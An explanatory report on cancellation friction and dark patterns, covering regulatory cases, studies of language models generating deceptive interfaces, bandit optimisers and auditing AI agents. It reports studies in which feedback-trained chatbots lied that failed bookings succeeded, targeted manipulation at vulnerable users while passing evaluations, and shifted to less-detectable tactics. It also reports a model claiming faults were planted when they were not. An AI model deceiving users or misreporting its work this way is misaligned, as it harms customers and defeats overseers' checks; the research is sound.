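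In January 2026, the FTC brought a case against JustAnswer, a site that sells answers from experts. According to Rijo, the FTC alleges that JustAnswer advertised access for one to five dollars, then charged up to $125 a month, and that it put the subscription fee in smaller type between the card details and the confirmation button. This is concealment at sign-up, but it leads people into subscriptions they must later notice and cancel.

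### Cases that began with the screen

Enforcement is simpler when the law compares two choices directly, as in the French cookie cases. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, requires refusing cookies to be as easy as accepting them. Its staff visited Google's and Facebook's sites in 2021 and found that people could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. On Facebook, the button that led to a refusal was labelled "Accept Cookies". At the end of that year, the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million, and gave them three months to offer an equally simple way to refuse.

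The CNIL's inspectors could establish the difference by recording both routes. The CNIL didn't have to find a memo, prove that either company intended to discourage people, or run an experiment to measure how many had given up. Farronato and colleagues later found that one extra click sharply reduces refusals, which suggests that the CNIL was right to treat that click as important.

In September 2025, the CNIL fined the clothing retailer SHEIN €150 million for a less visible problem. Inspectors had found in August 2023 that SHEIN's site placed cookies before visitors made a choice and kept placing them after visitors clicked to refuse. A screenshot of the refusal button would have looked acceptable, so the inspectors also had to examine what the site stored in the browser after each click.

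The same Amazon flow also came under scrutiny in Europe. In January 2021, the Norwegian Consumer Council published *You Can Log Out, but You Can Never Leave*, a screen-by-screen account of cancelling Prime, and consumer groups complained to regulators. In July 2022, the European Commission announced that Amazon would let customers in the European Union (EU) cancel in two clicks, through a clear cancel button. Amazon paid no fine, but the change came about 18 months after the report, on evidence that anyone with a Prime account could have collected. Americans kept the longer flow until spring 2023.

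EU consumer law covers most subscription traps of this kind. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also prohibits deceptive interfaces, except for practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made people take unnecessary steps to report illegal content and used confusing designs that could discourage them. These users were trying to report content, so comparing the process with sign-up or counting lost subscription fees would not have measured the harm.

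In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority has obtained remedies for people who forget that they are paying for a subscription. In 2022, Microsoft agreed to contact customers who were still paying for Xbox subscriptions they had stopped using, and to stop charging them if they remained inactive. Since April 2025, the authority has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court, as it previously had to.

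India began by publishing guidelines in 2023 that define 13 dark patterns, including the "subscription trap", which covers making cancellation impossible, complex or hard to find. In June 2025, its consumer authority told online platforms to audit themselves for dark patterns within three months. A self-audit can find careless mistakes cheaply, but a company that profits from an obstacle has little reason to report it.

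Australia's case against Uber shows how weak evidence of harm can affect a penalty. Between 2017 and 2021, the app warned some people who tried to cancel a ride that they might have to pay a fee, even though they were within the free cancellation period. Uber admitted that the warning was misleading and agreed with the Australian regulator on a penalty of A$26 million, which also covered inflated fare estimates for a taxi service. In December 2022, the judge reduced it to A$21 million and criticised both sides for giving him inadequate evidence about the harm to customers. The text of the warning and Uber's cancellation policy proved the breach, but not how many people had taken a ride they no longer wanted.

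Regulators also search for such practices together. In early 2024, consumer authorities from more than 20 countries examined 642 subscription websites and apps and found at least one possible dark pattern on about 76%. A parallel sweep by privacy authorities found them on 97% of more than 1,000 sites and apps. An EU sweep the year before looked for only three kinds and found at least one on 148 of 399 shopping sites (37%). The rates aren't comparable, because the teams chose different sites and looked for different things. The authorities did not treat each finding as proof of a breach.

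### What decided each case

The table lists the main cases that reached a result. The times run from the start of the conduct where that is known, and otherwise from the first inspection, complaint or lawsuit.

| Case | Friction | Decisive evidence | Outcome | Years to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Prime, United States | Six clicks and repeated offers before leaving | Page order for the one proven breach; internal documents and usage records for the rest | $2.5 billion settlement, no ruling on cancellation | 9 from the flow's launch |
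| Amazon Prime, EU | Long cancellation flow | Consumer groups' record of the screens | Two-click exit, no fine | 1.5 from complaint |
| SiriusXM, New York | Compulsory conversation with an agent | The required procedure and the company's own timings | Judge found a breach of ROSCA | 1 from lawsuit |
| Epic Games, United States | Hidden cancel and refund features | Internal tests, staff concerns and complaints | $245 million in refunds | About 5 from the game's launch |
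| Google and Facebook, France | More clicks to refuse cookies than to accept | Inspectors' own visits | Fines of €150 million and €60 million | Under 1 from inspection |
| SHEIN, France | Refusals that did not stop cookies | Inspectors' record of cookies placed after each click | Fine of €150 million | 2 from inspection |
| Uber, Australia | False warning of a cancellation fee | The warning's text, Uber's policy and its admission | Penalty of A$21 million | 5 from the first warnings |

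Outside evidence was enough where the legal requirement concerned something visible, such as the order of two pages or the number of clicks on two routes. Internal evidence mattered more where the law used a word like "simple", or where the enforcer wanted to show what executives had known. The different starting points make the times hard to compare, and Amazon's size and its resistance to the investigation also slowed the American case. Still, comparing the two Amazon cases suggests that a regulator seeking a better interface may need to prove less than one seeking a billion-dollar penalty.

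Even if nobody at Amazon had written down what Iliad was for, the FTC could still have won its claim based on the order of the sign-up pages. It could also have argued that the cancellation flow wasn't simple, using recordings, a survey and the company's data on who entered the flow and who finished. That argument would have been weaker without the memos, but the FTC wouldn't have needed to prove a bad purpose under ROSCA.

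The penalty would have been harder to justify. The FTC could have argued that any company of Amazon's size should know about ROSCA, and that the agency's 2021 demand for information had put Amazon on notice. But it would have had much less evidence that Amazon knew people were joining by accident or failing to cancel. The personal case against Lindsay and Ghani would have been weakened the most, because it relied heavily on reports that staff sent them.

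People made the decisions at Amazon, so staff had to explain the clearer pages to executives. A company that lets an optimizer choose among pages automatically may have no memo explaining the pages and no meeting at which anyone objected. It would probably still have the test results, unless it had deleted them. An enforcer could use those results to learn what the company gained from the harder page, but would first have to find out that the tests existed.

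## Testing interfaces that AI writes

Language models sometimes add manipulative designs that nobody asked for to a page. Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026) suggest two reasons in *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*. Models learn to write web pages largely from existing ones, where manipulative designs are common, so a model can reproduce one as an ordinary convention. Many models also write code as text without ever seeing the page it produces. Their training mostly rewards code that runs and passes tests, and code for a page with an almost invisible "No thanks" link can do both.

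A prompt that mentions sales has the same effect. A model tends to follow a request with the kind of text that follows similar material in its training data, and much of what people have written about raising sales recommends urgency, scarcity and prominent buttons. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments so far have measured only what models produce and have not traced a design back to the training data.

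### Whole pages for an invented shoe shop

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) had 20 people with some programming knowledge use ChatGPT to build pages for an invented shoe shop. Half made a product catalogue, and half made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each person then asked for two revisions to serve a business goal, such as selling more of the shop's own shoe. The researchers excluded anyone whose prompts named a design element, requested a particular visual change or used words like "force", so that the model made the design decisions.

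Six of the 20 pages contained a deceptive design in their first version. After two revisions all 20 did, with an average of five per page and a maximum of nine. ChatGPT invented customer reviews, added time limits and made competing shoes less prominent. It gave almost no warnings. The closest it came was when it suggested ticking the newsletter box in advance and noted that this needed care "to avoid negative reactions". Seventeen participants were satisfied with their pages, and only four criticised them as misleading or manipulative when asked about morality.

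The experiment can't show how much of the increase came from the business goal, because it included no pages revised twice without one. Some of the labels are also debatable. Of the 101 deceptive designs on the final pages, 30 belong to types that Krauß and colleagues added to the existing ontology. These include 18 discounts, which are neither real nor fake because the shop is invented.

Only two of the 101 were cases of obstruction, and both made prices harder to compare. Obstruction had little chance to appear because the tasks didn't involve cancelling, claiming a refund or deleting anything.

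### A thousand components from four models

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, ran a much larger test with matched prompts. They asked four models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) for 15 components of a shopping site, such as a search panel, a shopping cart and a form for cancelling a membership. All four were near the top of a public ranking when the study began, but their developers have since released newer models.

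The researchers used three versions of the instructions. The baseline asked for a realistic component without mentioning anyone's interests. The business version added nine goals, including maximising sales and minimising abandoned carts, and the user version added seven usability rules, such as giving clear feedback. Each model produced every combination six times, for a total of 1,080 components. Annotators with interaction design backgrounds labelled them using Gray and colleagues' ontology, and a label counted only if at least two annotators chose it.

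Of the 1,080 components, 603 (55.8%) had at least one deceptive design and 330 (30.6%) had two or more. A second experiment, on corrective prompts, brought the paper's total to 1,296 components, of which about 54% had at least one deceptive design.

Stating business goals raised the share from 52.5% to 68.3%. The usability rules lowered it from the same baseline to 46.7%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

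The overall rate of 55.8% depends heavily on which components the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate of how much AI-written code on the web is deceptive. All 72 banners advertising deals contained a deceptive design, as did 82% of the cancellation components, but only 6% of the search panels did.

### How much of it is friction

Many of the components contained more than one deceptive design. The table divides all 1,061 instances by high-level strategy.

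| Strategy | Instances | Share | Commonest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface interference | 671 | 63.2% | Colour meant to encourage an action (226) |
| Forced action | 167 | 15.7% | Compulsory registration or sign-in (109) |
| Social engineering | 149 | 14.0% | Stressing what a customer would lose (47) |
| Sneaking | 37 | 3.5% | High ratings without the number of reviewers (24) |
| Obstruction | 37 | 3.5% | No way to go back or undo an action (31) |

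Colour alone accounts for six times as many instances as obstruction. Another 114 instances of interface interference involved missing information, often a sign-up form that asked for an email address with no explanation of how the company would use it. This omission may break privacy law, but it doesn't make anything harder to do.

The obstruction figure leaves out some friction. A few cancellation components offered only a "Pause Membership" button, so the customer could not cancel, and Chen and colleagues labelled these as forced action. Compulsory registration also takes effort. But even if every forced action counts as friction, friction makes up only 19% of the instances.

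The business goals added 210 instances to the baseline of 294. Interface interference accounted for 175 of these and social engineering for 31, leaving a net increase of four across forced action, sneaking and obstruction. The experiment is good evidence that mentioning sales changes how a generated component looks and what it says, but almost no evidence that mentioning sales adds friction.

The ranking of the models also changes when only the strategies closest to friction count.

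| Model | Components with any deceptive design | Obstruction | Forced action |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.3% | 14 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 1 | 35 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 60.4% | 15 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.7% | 7 | 21 |

DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest overall rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, but DeepSeek-V3 had about twice as many instances of obstruction and forced action. A company that chose a model for its cancellation pages by the overall rate could easily choose one that produces more of both.

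Some of the interface interference may not have been visible on the screen. Each model also had to explain its colours and layout, what would make the component appear, and what users could do with it. The annotators read these explanations because they had found that the same button could seem harmless or manipulative depending on its purpose. One model justified red as a way to "create urgency or excitement". A model told to maximise sales is more likely to give such a reason, whatever the button looks like, so the explanations may account for part of the business effect. Colour also had little influence on people's choices in Farronato and colleagues' consent-banner experiment.

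### What a component shown alone leaves out

Testing components separately can overstate deception. A sign-up form without a privacy notice may end up on a page that has one at the bottom. A sign-in box with no close button traps people only if it covers the page they were using, and a developer might instead put it on a page of its own, which visitors could leave. The annotators knew that the box covered the page only from the model's description, which was there because the researchers had asked what would trigger each component.

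For friction, however, testing only single components probably understates the problem. One component can't contain three pages of retention offers or send a customer from a website to a phone line. Chen and colleagues also excluded JavaScript, the code that makes pages respond to users, so they could not observe an offer that appears only after someone clicks "cancel". Their prompt asked directly for a cancellation component, so the experiment could not show whether a model building a whole site would include one unasked or bury the link in a menu. The woman with the video subscription struggled mainly to find the link and get through the pages after it, and a test of one component would miss both problems.

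The whole pages in the shoe-shop experiment included some features that separate components lack, such as pop-ups that appeared when a visitor moved to close the page. But they were still single pages, and neither experiment followed a generated flow from a customer's first attempt to leave until the company confirmed the cancellation. We therefore can't estimate from them how often AI-written cancellation flows are obstructive.

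### Can a better prompt fix it?

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt, using two of the models and six of the component types. The first was an instruction to avoid deceptive or manipulative designs. The second defined such designs in six rules, and the third gave twelve rules based on human values such as privacy, autonomy and informed consent. The researchers generated 72 components with each addition and compared them with matching ones from the first experiment.

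| Prompt | Components with a deceptive design |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 54.2% |
| Usability rules | 56.9% |
| Avoid deception | 48.6% |
| Definition of deception | 45.8% |
| Human values | 38.9% |

The human-values prompt did best, but the differences among the five prompts were not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The comparison between just the human-values prompt and the baseline is compatible with anything from a fall of about 31 percentage points to a rise of one. Reliably detecting a real difference of the observed size would take about 165 components per prompt, more than twice as many as the study had.

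All of the improvement came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the human-values prompt, its number of deceptive components fell from 22 to 11 out of 36, while DeepSeek-V3's stayed at 17. A corrective prompt that works on one model may therefore do nothing on another, or on the next version of the same one.

The experiment doesn't show whether any of these prompts reduces friction, because the six component types did not include membership cancellation and the baseline components contained no obstruction for a prompt to remove.

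Asking a model to repair a finished page is an unreliable alternative. In a 2025 experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, GPT-4o removed the code behind possible dark patterns in 45% of cases when told to make page elements less manipulative, and it sometimes added new ones.

### Who should judge the results

A company that generates hundreds of test pages will want software to label them, and may wonder whether a model can judge as well as a person. *UX experts vs. AI* (Nwokeji, Nkwo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Human experts judged 200 interface images that GPT-4.1 had generated, in matched pairs with and without dark patterns, while language models judged 200 screenshots of interfaces that people had designed.

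The matched pairs are useful because they reveal false alarms as well as missed cases. But the human and automated labellers saw different images, so one group could have scored higher because it judged better or because its images were easier. A company choosing between them should give both the same mixture of images.

Planting known faults is another way to check labellers. To train a small detector, Mehta and colleagues had a larger model add faults to clean generated pages, such as a subscription page with no visible way to cancel. The larger model then compared the rendered page with the original to confirm that the fault was noticeable. This check was necessary because the model often reported success after adding only a hidden comment or a change too slight to see.

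An auditor can use the same method on a whole flow by planting a fault, such as a cancellation link under a misleading heading or an unnecessary confirmation page, and counting how many labellers notice it. A person should confirm each planted fault, since Mehta and colleagues relied on a model for this. Small models need particular care because, before its extra training, their detector recognised many tricks of wording but almost always missed a bright button beside a faint alternative.

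### A test to run before using a generator

Such a test should show what friction a model adds to a flow without being asked, and whether a business goal makes it add more. The tester should request complete working flows for tasks such as cancelling, claiming a refund and deleting an account, because most friction is not visible in separate components.

The prompts should match except for one sentence. For the video subscription, the plain prompt might ask for "the account pages for a monthly video service, including a way to cancel". The business version would add that the company wants fewer customers to leave, and a control version would add a sentence of similar length about a neutral topic such as loading speed. Some prompts should ask for account pages without mentioning cancellation, to see whether the model includes it anyway. Since the shoe-shop pages became more deceptive over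 two rounds of changes, the tester should also ask for two rounds of revisions with each version of the prompt.

In *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?*, Lin proposes adding a hostile prompt that asks for a cancellation flow as hard as possible to complete. This would show whether the tool refuses, and would supply obviously bad examples for checking the labellers. The proposed audit would collect 50 designs per tool for each kind of prompt, which is enough to reveal common problems but not to rule out rare ones. If none of 50 flows requires a phone call, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. Detecting a business effect as large as the one Chen and colleagues found would take about 150 samples per prompt. The tester should start a new session for each sample, spread the samples over several kinds of company, and record the exact model version.

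Labellers should not know which prompt produced a flow, or whether a person or a model designed it, so the tester has to remove the model's explanations and any revealing code comments, and shuffle the flows. At least two labellers should work through each flow, count its steps, inputs and prompts, and apply the two-question test. They can then read the explanations and record any labels they change, which would show how much the explanations affect the results.

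Lin proposes using software to flag suspicious designs based on contrast, button size and wording, and having people review only those. A flow with three unnecessary pages would pass that filter if its text were clear and its buttons equally prominent, so people should also check a random sample of unflagged flows.

The test also needs flows by human designers, because a model's rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. Mathur and colleagues' scan of shopping sites is a weak baseline for visual steering, because it covered only text and could hardly have found manipulative colours. Interface interference made up only 5.6% of the dark patterns in that scan, and Chen and colleagues compared this with their own results and concluded that human designers use visual steering more sparingly than models. A fairer baseline would come from designers who receive the same prompts as the model, with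 and without the business goal, and whose flows go to the same labellers.

The results should list obstruction, missing information and visual emphasis separately. Lin suggests a single severity score instead, in which guilt-inducing wording counts 1, obstruction counts 3 and direct financial harm counts 5. With those weights, a tool that produces three guilt-inducing messages scores the same as one that produces a single obstructive cancellation flow. A company worried about friction would need to know which of the two problems its tool had.

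Even if a generator passes the test, its next page may be worse than any in the sample, so someone still has to go through each flow before the company publishes it. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or its standing instructions. The test also can't predict which pages the company will keep if it later uses live results to choose among them.

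## Testing interfaces that AI tunes to a target

When a company automatically selects cancellation pages based on live results, a customer may see one that nobody at the company chose. An auditor then has to test the selection process as well as the pages.

### How software picks a winner

The process starts with a pool of variants of the video subscription's cancellation flow. One might have a single confirmation page, another might add the half-price offer, and a third might follow the offer with a survey. Staff or a language model can write the variants. The software randomly assigns each customer who clicks "cancel" to a variant and records whether she is still a subscriber at the end of the visit. Its only target is to raise the share of customers who stay.

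In an ordinary A/B test, the split between versions stays fixed until the test ends, and a person then reads the results and chooses a version. A multi-armed bandit moves customers towards the better version while the test is running. It takes its name from a gambler who must find the best-paying of several slot machines without losing too much on the others.

Thompson sampling is a common bandit rule. For each variant, the software counts how many customers stayed and how many left, and uses those counts to estimate a range of plausible retention rates. When a new customer arrives, it draws one rate at random from each variant's range and shows her the variant with the highest draw. A variant with little data has a wide range, so it is still shown sometimes, while one that has retained few customers over many trials is rarely shown. If flow A has kept 10 of its first 100 customers and flow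 B has kept 22 of its first 100, the next customer has about a 99% chance of seeing flow B.

*Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a large deployment of this rule to choose preview images for short videos. The gains grew as the software moved viewers from untested images to proven ones, and grew again once the platform applied it to everyone, because it learned faster with more traffic. Far fewer people cancel a subscription than open a video site, so the rule would take longer to settle on a version of a cancellation flow.

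With personalization, the software estimates a separate retention rate for each kind of customer, perhaps by plan, length of membership and recent use. It may then give daily viewers a short cancellation process and people who haven't logged in for months a long one.

### A winner that persuades fewer people

In this invented example, 1,000 people start to cancel in each of two flows.

| | Flow A | Flow B |
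|---|---|---|
| Started to cancel | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Still subscribed afterwards | 100 | 220 |
| Stayed but still wanted to leave | 20 | 150 |
| Persuaded to stay | 80 | 70 |

The optimizer picks B because 22% is more than 10%. But B persuaded ten fewer people than A, and its whole advantage comes from 130 more people who wanted to leave and didn't manage to. The optimizer has no goal of wearing people out, but it receives the same signal from a customer who gave up as from one who liked the offer.

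Counting subscribers later helps only if the wait is long. Suppose everyone who was persuaded stays, and each of the others has an 85% chance every month of failing to leave, as Miller and colleagues estimated for inert newspaper subscribers. After n months, A has 80 + 20 × 0.85ⁿ subscribers left and B has 70 + 150 × 0.85ⁿ. A overtakes B only when 130 × 0.85ⁿ falls below 10, which happens in month 16. B would stay ahead in total subscription payments for more than six years, so a company that tunes for revenue would choose B too.

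The optimizer could choose correctly only if it had some measure of the third row. One possible measure is later use of the service, as in the FTC's case against Amazon. By that measure, a customer who never plays another video would not count as a success.

### What companies use on departing customers

Several firms sell cancellation flows that tune themselves. Churnkey's *Adaptive Offers* is a guide to a feature that learns which discount to show each departing customer. The merchant sets limits, such as 20% to 40% off for one to three months, and the software tries the combinations in between. (Those limits allow 15 combinations, although the guide counts 21.)

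The company's sales page, also titled *Adaptive Offers* and updated in February 2026, describes three weeks of wide experimentation, convergence in weeks four to eight, and continued adjustment after that. By the company's own figures, this saves 34% more customers than fixed offers do, with 47% lower discount costs. The guide measures success by accepted offers and revenue, neither of which shows whether the customer still wanted to leave.

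The friction in a cancellation flow comes from the steps around a discount, not the discount itself. A customer who gets 25% off when her neighbour gets 35% has a complaint about price. Churnkey lets a merchant build a flow from up to five steps: an offer, a survey, a free-text question, a final offer, and a confirmation page that can list what the customer will lose. The merchant can require answers and set a minimum length for them. People choose these steps, and the software tunes the offer within them.

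The billing company Chargebee has gone further, with algorithms that use account data to send each subscriber to the cancel experience "most likely to deflect the cancellation", according to its *Smart Routing (Beta)*. The algorithms choose among whole experiences that the merchant has built, which can differ in how many pop-ups and compulsory questions they contain. This rule could therefore favour flow B for the same reason as in the invented example. Chargebee offered Smart Routing to companies with at least 1,000 cancellations a month, and started it on a small share of them. The page is undated and doesn't report which experiences performed best. Chargebee's *Retention* shows that the company has since moved the product into a newer one, so current use of Smart Routing is undocumented. A separate tool, described in *Creating offers with Retention AI*, writes the text of offers and rewrites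 existing ones to improve their performance.

Apple gives developers less control over the cancellation process. Under its *Retention Messaging API*, still in pre-release, a customer who taps "Cancel Subscription" sees one confirmation page with a message from the developer, who can choose the message in real time. Apple supplies the page and its cancel button, and forbids misleading content. A developer could use a bandit algorithm to choose the message, but Apple's document doesn't describe a learning rule.

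None of these documents describes software that invents delays or extra steps by itself. They are product guides and don't record how merchants used the products. Large subscription companies may run their own systems and have little reason to publish the results. The public learned about Amazon's tests on Prime through a leak and a lawsuit.

### No single screen to test

To find the variants that one recorded cancellation misses, an auditor has to go back, and the number of visits depends on how rarely the company shows the one she is looking for. If the software shows it at random to a share p of users, the chance of missing it on every one of n independent visits is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that figure must be no more than 0.05, so

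n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If a service assigns variants at random on each visit, a tester needs 149 visits for a 95% chance of seeing a variant shown to 2% of users, and 598 for one shown to 0.5%. If the service handles a million cancellation attempts a year, the rarer variant would still appear in about 5,000 of them.

The visits have to be independent, which usually means new accounts. Churnkey shows each customer the same offer on every attempt, so an auditor who tries to cancel 149 times from one account learns about only one offer. Only authenticated customers can open its flows, so a crawler without an account can't reach them. At a hypothetical price of $12 a month, 149 new subscriptions would cost $1,788, not including the cost of analysis.

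The share of customers who see each variant also changes over time. A bandit may show a losing variant to 2% of customers in one week and 0.5% a few weeks later. An auditor who planned 149 visits based on the 2% share would have only a 53% chance of seeing the variant once the share fell to 0.5%. If she spreads the visits over two months, her sample will mix several stages of the tuning, but if she makes them all in one week, the software may still be showing offers almost at random.

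Personalization makes detection harder still, because the formula holds only if every visit has the same chance of getting the harshest flow. Suppose the 2% who see that flow have all subscribed for over two years and rarely log in. New test accounts then have no chance of seeing it, however many the auditor creates. Churnkey's sales page lists length of membership, engagement and risk of leaving among the factors its software uses, and an auditor can't quickly fake a two-year history.

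She could test each type of customer separately, but she would first have to guess which traits matter. Four lengths of membership, three plans and two levels of use make 24 types. Finding a variant shown to 2% of the customers of any one type would take 24 × 149 = 3,576 accounts.

The cancellation flow can also vary with the customer's location. Churnkey's *Click-to-Cancel Compliance* explains that the software infers a customer's location from browser data, billing details and internet address, then shows a "Cancel Now" link throughout the flow where the merchant's settings call for one. One setting covers the European Union, California and New York, and another covers every US state. Both are on by default, but if a merchant turns off only the second, customers in California see the link and customers in Texas don't. A tester working from California would therefore report that customers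 can cancel easily.

Auditors can avoid part of this problem by recruiting real customers who already want to leave, because these customers have their own histories and the optimizer treats them like anyone else. If 400 of them try to cancel and 60 fail, the auditor has a failure rate for the whole mixture of variants without having to identify any of them. She still won't know which variant caused the failures, and the average can hide a small group who fare much worse than the rest. The company's own logs could reveal both the variant responsible and any such group.

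### Does tuning produce manipulation unasked?

The clearest evidence that tuning to a target can produce manipulation comes from chatbots. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on approval ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to these users, then learned from the conversations they rated especially high or low.

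In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed without their seeing it. They tended to rate the chatbot badly if it admitted the error. Over several rounds, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to question whether the trip was a good idea, or to keep asking for more details, though nobody had told it to do any of this. The extra questions are very close to manipulative friction, since they take effort to answer, don't help book the ticket and protect the chatbot's rating.

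Williams and colleagues also tried a therapy setting in which only some users would reward the model for encouraging harmful habits, such as drug use. When those users made up just 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their habits and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the untrained model, and a random sample of its conversations would mostly have looked fine. A cancellation flow tuned to customer data could likewise show its worst variant to only a few customers, and a random sample would mostly miss it.

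The users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers chose settings that rewarded manipulation. The results therefore show that training can find a manipulative strategy when one scores higher, but not how often one would score higher in a real business.

Outside such settings, the measured effects can be much smaller. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models on the choices of simulated audiences for sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Harmful content rose on 18 of 20 measures and fell on two. In the sales task, however, misrepresentation of the product remained rare: it rose from 0.91% of pitches to at most 1.43% for one model, and from 2.28% to at most 2.60% for the other. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The method that produced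 the sales gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. For the first model, the largest rise in misrepresentation came with almost no gain in sales, so dishonesty doesn't seem to have won that model customers.

A later experiment helps explain when an optimizer picks out particular people. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot on simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a forum where readers had voted on who was at fault. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, the chatbot sided with people who were at fault 3 to 4 points more often, even when those people asked it to be honest. When training users stated what they wanted, the chatbot instead sided with the validation-seekers almost every time and became stricter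 with the others.

For interfaces, this suggests that how an auditor can catch an optimizer depends on what data it has about customers. Software that can't tell customers apart has to treat them all alike, so any test account may reveal a manipulative change, but if it has each customer's history, it can limit the change to the people it works on. Applying this to cancellation pages is a guess, because the experiment was about flattery in one small model, but it agrees with what Williams and colleagues found.

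But Zhang and colleagues also found that the same procedure left their main model where it had started when no training users wanted validation. Tuning to people's reactions was harmless when none of those reactions rewarded harmful behavior.

Some optimizers put less pressure on users than the policies they replace. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) reports a randomized test at a subscription shopping service, where the customers most likely to leave responded badly to messages urging them to stay. A model trained to predict who would respond well contacted fewer people, and retention was 2.35% higher than under the old policy. Optimizing for retention reduced annoying messages here, but it wouldn't prevent a mild obstacle that customers don't notice.

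A broader target can also help. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026), from Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot, compared targets on simulated conversations. Rewarding only users' agreement raised predicted retention, but users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. A combination of 26 signals raised predicted retention further without increasing distress. In a live test, the chatbot trained on this combination kept more users, and signs of constructive engagement also improved. A target that penalised long messages had the highest predicted retention, so software that selected for retention alone would have chosen it, but the company rejected it because users disclosed less.

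*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chatbot whose developers found that users often give a thumbs-up as they say goodbye, when flattery is common. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up would learn to flatter, so the developers stopped using predicted approval as a direct training target and kept it as one of several scores for ranking replies.

None of these studies tuned a cancellation flow and measured whether the number of steps changed. In the closest real case, Amazon executives went back to a less clear Prime sign-up page after a clearer one reduced membership. A bandit algorithm with the same two pages and the same target would also have selected the less clear page, without anyone deciding to use it. How often commercial optimizers do this is unknown.

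### When someone caps the clicks

A regulator or a cautious manager might respond by limiting the number of clicks. The optimizer will then search for ways to raise retention that the limit doesn't cover. The figures in this table are invented.

| Variant | Clicks | Forced wait | Exit link | Kept per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | None | "Cancel" | 80 |
| Repeated offers | 6 | None | "Cancel" | 220 |
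| Vague label | 3 | None | "Manage my plan" | 190 |
| Slow page | 3 | 40 seconds | "Cancel" | 150 |

With no limit on clicks, the flow with repeated offers keeps the most people. A limit of three clicks rules it out, and the flow with the vague label then keeps the most, with most of the same effect. If the regulator also requires the word "Cancel", the flow with the slow page keeps the most. The plain flow always keeps the fewest, so it is selected only when the rules have excluded every other flow in the pool. Each rule does reduce the number of people kept, so the limits help somewhat, but a regulator who measured only clicks would have judged the first rule a complete success.

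Williams and colleagues saw a shift of this kind in their booking experiment. When they used a second model to remove training conversations it judged harmful, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk people out of travelling instead, which the second model detected less reliably. Mixing in ordinary safety training also did little, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the data.

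People make the same substitution. Before a California law on online cancellation took effect in July 2022, Chargebee's *6 steps to California friendly online cancel flow* advised merchants to let Californians cancel in one or two clicks, with no compulsory survey questions or final confirmation box. It also suggested testing "manage my plan" instead of "cancel" as a label, and sending residents of other states through the fuller flow to compare how many stayed. The click count in California would fall, but some of the effort could shift to finding the button or to customers in other states.

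An optimizer can shift the burden only into features it can vary. Software that varies only the size and length of a discount can't slow a page down, and a developer can't move the cancel button on Apple's confirmation page. The risk grows when a language model writes new variants, because they can include any wording the model can produce. Limiting what may vary is therefore a stronger safeguard than limiting one number, although the company also gives up some harmless improvements.

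The auditor's best option is to measure outcomes that every kind of burden affects, such as how often people who have been told to cancel finish and how long they take from first click to confirmation. Comparing these with results from a plain flow can reveal added burden whether it comes from a sixth click, a slow page or a badly named link. Such a test can need hundreds of people per group, and the optimizer may change the flow before the last of them has finished. Each participant's record should therefore include the date and every screen they saw, so that the auditor can check whether the result comes from a variant the company has already dropped.

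## Testing agents that speak for the company

Suppose the video company replaces its cancellation pages with a chat with a company agent, an AI system that talks to customers for the company. The woman types that she wants to cancel. The agent asks what she disliked about the service. She repeats her request, and it offers her half price for three months. She refuses, and it offers to pause her account. She refuses again, and the agent replies that the company has to review her account before closing it, and that the review won't finish until after her next payment. When she asks how to avoid that payment, the agent thanks her for her patience and links to a help article, and she closes the window without having cancelled.

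Counting steps from screen to screen would miss nearly all the friction an agent adds, because the conversation never leaves the first screen. Counting messages isn't much better, since a single reply can contain a warning, two offers and a question. The agent may also say something different to the next customer, so there is no fixed flow to record.

### What to count in a conversation

An auditor can still count things in a transcript. The last column of the table applies each measure to the exchange above.

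| Measure | What to count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to completion | The customer's messages from her first clear request until the company's records show that it is done | 5, not completed |
| Offers after a refusal | Offers the agent makes after the customer has turned one down | 1 |
| Needless questions | Questions whose answers the task doesn't require | 1 |
| Evasions | Replies that pass over what the customer asked without making an offer or asking a question | 1 |
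| False statements about rights | Claims about entitlements, fees, deadlines or required steps that contradict the written terms | 1, if the terms require no review |

The count should stop when the company's records change, not when the agent says it has finished. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through.

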